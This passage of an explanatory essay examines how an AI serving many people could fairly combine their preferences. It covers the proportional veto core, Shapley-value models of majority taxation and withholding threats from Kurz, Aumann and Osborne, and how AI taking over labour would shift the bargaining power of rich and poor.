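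The veto core uses only how each person ranks the policies. If we instead added up the reward functions and maximised the total, doubling all of one person's scores would change the result, even though their ranking stayed the same. The veto core represents each policy by how often the AI ends up taking each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a geometric shape, and we can measure any set of them by its share of the shape's volume.

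A group with 60% of the people can veto 60% of the policies. More precisely, the group blocks a policy if all its members prefer every policy in some other set that makes up slightly more than 40% of the total volume. A policy is in the proportional veto core if no group can block it.

Suppose the AI repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and a policy is the fraction of the time it chooses A. Of 100 people, 70 want A as often as possible and 30 want B as often as possible. If a policy chooses A less than 70% of the time, the 70 prefer more than 30% of all policies to it and can block it. If it chooses A more than 70% of the time, the 30 prefer more than 70% of all policies to it and can block it. So the AI must choose A about 70% of the time, much like the 7–3 split of the ten rules.

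The veto core is never empty, as long as a group needs some small margin to block. A simple procedure finds a policy in it. The n people take turns removing the policies they like least, and each removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume. Some policies remain at the end, and the AI can pick the one with the highest total reward. Each turn requires a modest number of volume calculations, which a computer can do approximately in polynomial time.

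Alamdari and colleagues also study a goal that ignores the size of groups. They prove that some policy is at least as good for each person as about 37% of all policies, however many people there are. An algorithm can look for a policy that raises this percentage as far as possible for everyone. In the example, that policy would choose A half the time, which gives the 30 people as much influence as the 70. Other voting rules are harder to use. Finding the policy that the largest number of people rank first is NP-hard, and so is getting reasonably close to it.

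In a simulation, an AI could inspect only one of five warehouses at a time, and five people each cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.02 when the AI maximised the common percentage, 0.29 when it maximised the lowest reward and 0.44 when it maximised the total reward. The last two figures were so high partly because people's rewards had different scales. The simulation did not test the veto core.

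Measuring policies by volume has a serious weakness, because the result depends on how the designer lists the AI's actions. If the designer splits action A into two identical actions, A1 and A2, there are more ways to choose A often, so policies that do so take up more of the volume. The policies that choose A less than a fraction x of the time now make up x² of the volume instead of x. The veto core then requires x² to be 0.7, so the AI must choose A about 84% of the time instead of 70%, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Whoever describes the AI's options could use this to favour one side.

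### Compared with a market

The proportional core and the veto core give each of the n people an equal share of influence, whereas a person's influence in a market depends on what they own. This resembles giving everyone's AI agent the same amount of virtual currency, except that people use their shares to influence one common decision.

Suppose again that half the population earns $9,000 a year and the other half $3,000, and everyone pays a tenth of their income into a common fund. The fund can pay for eight projects of equal cost. The rich approve of one set and the poor of another. Since the two groups are equally large, the proportional core requires a 4–4 split. Each poor person pays $300 but has $600 spent on projects they want. The rich in effect transfer $300 to each poor person, a tenth of that person's income. The split remains stable however much the population grows.

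If groups could instead leave with what they had paid in, the rich could take three quarters of the money and pay for six of their own projects, so only a 6–2 split would be stable. Counting each rich person as three voters in the proportional core gives the same result. The existence theorem covers this case too, so it gives no reason to prefer equal votes to votes in proportion to wealth. Somebody has to choose between them, just as somebody has to assign budgets before trade.

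The argument for equal votes is strongest when nobody has a prior claim to what the group decides about, as with an AI's rules of conduct or a fund of new wealth that the AI creates. It is weaker when the AI depends on property that some people could withdraw. If the bloc of 30 voters owned all the computers, it might refuse to settle for three rules out of ten. The proportional core does not account for this threat. It also protects people who could not run an AI themselves, since their claim does not depend on being able to leave.

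These cores also don't depend on how strongly people feel. Suppose each of the 30 voters would pay up to $100 for a fourth rule, and each of the 70 would accept $10 to give up their seventh. The smaller bloc could pay the larger one $700 and still gain $2,300. Everyone would then prefer 6–4 to 7–3, but the larger bloc would block 6–4 if it weren't paid. An AI could let people trade influence, but the rich could then buy it from the poor, and the decision would depend on wealth again.

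A group that can block might also be a sign that one AI should not serve everybody. Berker and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Vincent Conitzer and others that suggests using such groups to decide when to create separate AI systems. This works for rules that affect only an AI's own users. But a separate system for 30% of humanity with its own rule about dangerous research could put the other 70% at risk, so everyone would still have to decide that rule together.

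## A majority that can tax and a minority that can withhold

Equal votes over an AI's rules do not affect anyone's property, but a majority that can tax can use its votes to take property. A rich person can then no longer protect goods just by refusing to trade them. *Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) models a democracy in which any group with more than half the population may take everything the others own, but the others may destroy their property first. A strike, for example, destroys working time that a government could have taxed.

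The core is not useful here. It is empty if a majority can count on taking the minority's goods. If the minority destroys those goods first, the core contains only the market outcome, as though nobody could tax. Kurz and Aumann instead used a version of the Shapley value in which the outcome is a compromise based on both sides' threats.

### From threats to a compromise

In this version, every group announces what it would do if negotiations failed. Nobody carries out these threats, which serve only to influence the agreement. Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) explain in *Power and Public Goods* that a group therefore chooses the threat that maximises the difference between its own payoff and everybody else's, so hurting the other side helps as much as protecting itself. A majority threatens to take everything, and a minority threatens to destroy everything it owns. If both carried out their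 threats, the majority would have only its own goods and the minority would have nothing.

We can apply this to the rich-and-poor economy, where the market gives each rich person 9 and each poor person 3. Suppose first that utility is linear in these numbers, so nobody minds risk. Imagine that eight billion people join a group one at a time in random order. The group almost always contains nearly equal numbers of rich and poor people, and what each newcomer adds depends on when they join:

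- In the first half of the order, a newcomer adds nothing, because the group is still a minority and can't protect its goods.
- In the second half, a rich newcomer adds 9 and a poor one adds 3, as in a market.
- The person who turns the group into a majority adds everything that half of humanity can produce, which is 24 billion. Each person has a one in eight billion chance of being in this position, so it is worth 3 to everybody.

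On average, a rich person adds 7.5 (half of 9, plus 3) and a poor person adds 4.5 (half of 3, plus 3). Taxing all income at 50% and sharing the revenue equally would produce the same division. If a poor person's 3 units are worth $3,000 a year, each poor person gains $1,500 a year.

Without the power to tax, a newcomer would add 9 or 3 at every point in the order, so the Shapley value would equal the market outcome. *Values of Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (Aumann, 1975) proves that this value and competitive equilibrium lead to the same allocations in markets where each trader is too small to affect the outcome. The change from 9 and 3 to 7.5 and 4.5 therefore comes from the power to tax, not from using the Shapley value instead of the core.

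### The tax condition

When people dislike risk, we need a common unit for their utilities. Let e be a person's income before tax, x their income after tax, and u(x) their utility, with u(0) = 0. We can express this utility in units of income by dividing u(x) by the marginal utility u′(x), which is the utility of one more unit of income.

Someone who joins a group that is already a majority adds their own utility, u/u′, and whatever income they give up to the others, e − x. This happens half the time. Everyone also has the same chance of creating the majority, which is worth half the population's average of u/u′. If we call that average C, the value of a person's contribution equals the utility they receive when

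u/u′ = ½(u/u′ + e − x) + ½C

Multiplying by 2 and rearranging gives the tax condition:

x + u(x)/u′(x) = e + C

Income after tax, plus the ratio of utility to marginal utility, equals income before tax plus a constant. *An Analysis of Power in Exchange Economies* (Osborne 1979) contains a general theorem that leads to the same condition. It also shows that strict majority rule isn't essential, because the taxes are the same if a group's power grows in proportion to its size, so that 30% of the population can secure 30% of what its own goods would produce.

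With linear utility, u/u′ is x and C is 6, so 2x = 9 + 6 for a rich person and 2x = 3 + 6 for a poor one, which again gives 7.5 and 4.5. If utility is the square root of income, u/u′ is 2x and C is 12. A rich person then has 3x = 9 + 12, or x = 7, and a poor person has 3x = 3 + 12, or x = 5.

The condition also shows why the marginal tax rate, the share of an extra unit of income that a person loses, is at least 50%. If someone's income after tax rises by a small amount d, their utility rises by u′ times d. This raises u/u′ by d if marginal utility stays the same, and by more than d if marginal utility falls as people get richer. The left side of the condition therefore rises by at least 2d. The right side rises only by the increase in income before tax, so the person keeps at most half of that increase.

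When utility is income raised to the power β, the marginal tax rate is 1/(1 + β). The rate is 50% for linear utility (β = 1), 67% for square-root utility (β = 0.5) and 91% for β = 0.1. In that last case, the rich get 6.27 and the poor get 5.73.

Economists call u/u′ the fear of ruin. Suppose someone with an income of 7 can win 0.14 by risking all of it. With linear utility, they would accept at most about a 2% chance of losing everything, but with square-root utility only about 1%. The rich have more to lose than the poor, and the more strongly people fear ruin, the more the rich give up to avoid a breakdown.

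The condition can also give people with equal incomes very different amounts. If one rich person had linear utility and everyone else had square-root utility, that person would get 10.5, more than their income before tax, while other rich people would get 7. An AI that divided income in this way would have to ask people how they felt about risk, and everyone would gain by understating their fear of it.

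Even a marginal rate of 91% does not discourage work in this model, because each person pays or receives a fixed sum that their later choices can't change. The rate describes only how these sums differ between people. *Political and Market Equilibria with Income Taxes* (Snyder, 1985) notes that little can be said in general about the shape of the tax schedule, which may be progressive or regressive.

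### Property that its owners cannot destroy

Osborne (1984), in *Why Do Some Goods Bear Higher Taxes than Others?*, extended the model to distinguish land from labour. A majority can take all the land, but if it tries to take the minority's labour, they can refuse to work. Landowners therefore have weak threats, and the marginal tax rate on land is always higher than the rate on labour. If a simple majority is enough to impose taxes, the rate on land is 100%.

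The rich-and-poor economy fits this model well, since X represents capital and Y working time. Everyone has the same 6 units of Y, so a 100% tax on capital leads to full equality. Osborne also allowed for rules requiring a larger majority, under which a group too small to tax others may still be large enough to avoid being taxed. The table applies Osborne's formulas to the example with linear utility.

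| Votes needed to tax | Rich and poor, if owners can destroy both goods | Tax rates on capital and labour, if owners can destroy only labour | Rich and poor, if owners can destroy only labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 7.5 and 4.5 | 100% and 41% | 6 and 6 |
| Two thirds | 8 and 4 | 67% and 30% | 7 and 5 |
| Three quarters | 8.25 and 3.75 | 50% and 23% | 7.5 and 4.5 |
| Everyone | 9 and 3 | 0% and 0% | 9 and 3 |

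Larger required majorities protect the rich because they make it harder to assemble a group that can tax. If taxing requires everyone's consent, the power to tax disappears and the market outcome returns. So a shared AI's constitution would be much less egalitarian if it required three quarters of the AI's principals to approve any transfer than if it required half, even if nobody ever called a vote.

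The distribution of votes also matters. Suppose owners can destroy both goods, utility is linear and a simple majority can tax. If only the poor could vote, they would get 7.5 each and the rich 4.5 each. If only the rich could vote, they would get 10.5 each and the poor 1.5, which is less than the poor would get in a market. If votes were proportional to income, the rich would again get 9 each and the poor 3.

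Osborne considers political influence that depends on wealth, for instance through lobbying. In a class of examples, the tax system is progressive if influence rises less than proportionally with wealth. If influence rises more than proportionally, the poor pay taxes to subsidise the rich. Rich principals who could influence an AI's developers might therefore get the AI to redistribute wealth from the poor to them.

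### Votes over a public good

In *Voting for Public Goods*, Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1983) found that votes don't affect which public goods society produces if nobody can be excluded from them. Society produces the same goods whether or not minorities may produce any of their own. In their 1987 paper, Aumann and colleagues proved more generally that the goods provided don't depend on who can vote.

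Their example has equal numbers of television fans and book lovers, with equal resources and mirror-image tastes. Only the television fans can vote, and society has to divide a budget between television programmes and libraries. The model still predicts an equal division.

Suppose people can sell their votes and the fans plan to spend three quarters of the budget on television. The book lovers would gain more from an equal division than the fans would lose, so they can afford to buy the fans' votes. They need only slightly more than half of these votes, and every fan would rather be among those paid than among those left out, so the fans undercut each other until a vote costs almost nothing. If there are 100 million fans, each gives up only about a hundred-millionth of their television programming by selling a vote.

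People won't sell their votes for a trivial sum when the vote is over redistribution, because those in the minority may lose property and those in the majority may receive a share of it. The same is true when the majority can exclude the minority from a public good.

A redistribution plan resembles a public good in that the whole population lives under one plan. Aumann and colleagues explain that the two differ in the number of possible choices. With unlimited plans, a majority can single out any group for a loss. If only a few kinds of plan are allowed, voters can help themselves only by also helping many others, and the distribution of votes again stops mattering.

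This suggests that, for an AI, who may vote on its common rules of conduct matters less than who may vote on how to divide what it produces. But the informal argument depends on people being free to trade votes, or at least to make side payments. If an AI's constitution prohibited both, the television fans in the example could vote for more television. Book lovers would then have good reason to prefer a rule such as the proportional core, which protects them without requiring them to buy anything.

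### What people could withhold once AI does most of the work

A poor person's 4.5 is made up of 1.5 from labour and 3 from the vote. Suppose AI takes over most work, so that labour's share of output falls from a half to a tenth while the total stays at 12 per pair. The market would then give each rich person 11.4 and each poor person 0.6.

| What a poor person gets | Labour produces half of output | Labour produces a tenth of output |
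|---|---|---|
| Market outcome | 3 | 0.6 |
| Compromise, if everyone can vote | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Compromise, if only the rich can vote | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Compromise, if everyone can vote and owners can't destroy capital | 6 | 6 |

When labour becomes less valuable, a poor person loses about a quarter of their income if they can vote and four fifths if they can't. A strike would have little effect on an economy that barely needs workers, so the poor would depend almost entirely on their political power.

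These calculations probably understate how much bargaining power workers have now and could lose. Osborne points out that workers in essential industries can be powerful even if they are a small part of the population, because they can form a union and refuse to cooperate with everyone else. The Shapley value leaves out this power because it assumes that everyone is equally willing to join any group. If AI could replace dockworkers or power-station engineers, their unions would lose this power.

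AI may also weaken the majority's political power. In Osborne's account of the model, a government has to compromise because it can control the economy only if individuals and groups cooperate. Today it needs the cooperation of tax officials, police officers and soldiers, among others. If AI systems did their work, a majority could win every vote and still be unable to collect a tax that the people controlling those systems opposed. The 3 units from the vote would then be no safer than the 1.5 from labour.

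The owners of AI could also make threats. A data centre resembles land, because a government can seize it and keep running it. A model's trained parameters are more like labour, because their owner can delete them. If deletion made the seized computers nearly useless, the compromise would be closer to the one in which owners can destroy everything. With labour's share at a tenth, this would give each rich person 8.7 and each poor person 3.3, instead of 6 each. Backup copies in public hands would weaken the threat and so raise the poor's share, even if nobody used them.

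Instead of destroying an AI, its owners might move it beyond the majority's reach. If every minority could keep using all its property as productively as before, the majority could not tax it, and the market outcome would return. If every minority could save half of what its property would produce, the marginal tax rate with linear utility would fall from 50% to 25%. In the original example, the rich would then get 8.25 and the poor 3.75. A majority that wants to redistribute therefore has to care about how productive leavers would be, just as much as a designer who relies on voluntary participation does.

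Governments would have to raise more of their revenue from capital as labour's share of output falls. If owners can destroy only labour, and labour produces half of output, the compromise taxes labour at 41%. This raises about 2.5 units per pair, while the tax on capital raises 6. When labour produces a tenth of output, its tax rate falls to 33% and the tax raises only 0.4 units, compared with 10.8 from capital. Osborne notes that traditional tax theory also recommends taxing land more heavily than labour, but for a different reason. The supply of land doesn't fall when a government taxes it, so the tax causes little waste. This argument is weaker for computing capacity, which investors may stop building if they expect a majority to take it.

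### Problems with sharing by threat

The Shapley value is a reasonable compromise, but people won't necessarily stick to it. It gives each rich person 7.5 and each poor person 4.5, and all the rich could do better by leaving with half of the poor. Two rich people and one poor person can produce 20.785 on their own, but the compromise gives them only 19.5. The group that left would make up three quarters of the population, so the remaining quarter could not tax it. An AI that needed an agreement no group could profitably leave would therefore have to reject this one.

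Snyder explains that majority redistribution might be unstable because people in the minority can always offer some members of the majority a better deal. One would therefore expect tax burdens to change frequently, but tax schedules in advanced democracies had been fairly stable and generally redistributed modest amounts. The stability is encouraging for an AI that relies on a political compromise, but modest redistribution fits poorly with a model in which marginal rates can never be below 50%. One possible reason for the mismatch is that real taxpayers can hide income or work less. In Snyder's own model, people respond to high taxes by moving into an untaxed underground economy.

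The compromise also depends on whether rich and poor people act as separate blocs. Suppose a slight majority of the population is poor and always votes together. If talks broke down, the rich would destroy their capital, leaving both sides with nothing because labour is useless without capital in this example. With linear utility, they would therefore split the gains equally and get about 6 each. If a slight majority were rich and voted together, they could keep their own goods and secure 8.49 each, while the poor could secure nothing. The rich would then get about 10.2 each and the poor about 1.8.

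A few votes could thus move the poor from 6 to 1.8. Osborne's dissertation warns that the assumption of equal willingness to cooperate may fail with two very different types of people, as here. It also cites examples by Alvin Roth in which this kind of value gives positive payoffs to players with no power. *A Bibliography of Cooperative Games*, by Hart, lists several replies by Aumann and a 1996 article by Hart and Mas-Colell on a related value that can differ from competitive equilibrium even in large economies. The agreement between the value and the market is therefore less general than Aumann's theorem might suggest.

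Many of the threats are also hard to believe. A minority that destroys its property is left with nothing, so it would do better to give the property up for even a small payment. If the majority expected this, the threat wouldn't work. Osborne shows that when a minority can't destroy anything, everyone ends up with equal wealth, at least for a class of utility functions that includes the square root. Linear utility is outside that class but gives the same result in the example. Any majority then has all the goods, so the only person who adds value is the one who turns a group into a majority, and everyone is equally likely to be that person. The rich therefore get 7.5 instead of 6 because of a threat they would probably regret carrying out.

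The rich minority could make its threat to withhold credible by committing in advance, such as by building an AI that automatically deletes its parameters if somebody seizes it. In the example, this commitment would be worth up to 1.5 units to each rich person. A rule that rewards people according to the damage they could do gives them a reason to become more dangerous. An AI that adopted such a rule to avoid conflict could end up serving a population that had spent years preparing to sabotage it.

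People may also refuse an agreement because they resent the threats behind it. In the ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues first tested in 1982, one person proposes how to divide some money and another can accept or leave both with nothing. Many people reject small shares, although accepting would make them richer. This resentment makes threats of destruction more believable, since people sometimes harm themselves to punish others, but it also makes the compromise harder to reach. A poor person might accept 4.5 as the result of a fair vote but reject it on learning that it would have been 6 if the rich had not threatened to wreck their machines.
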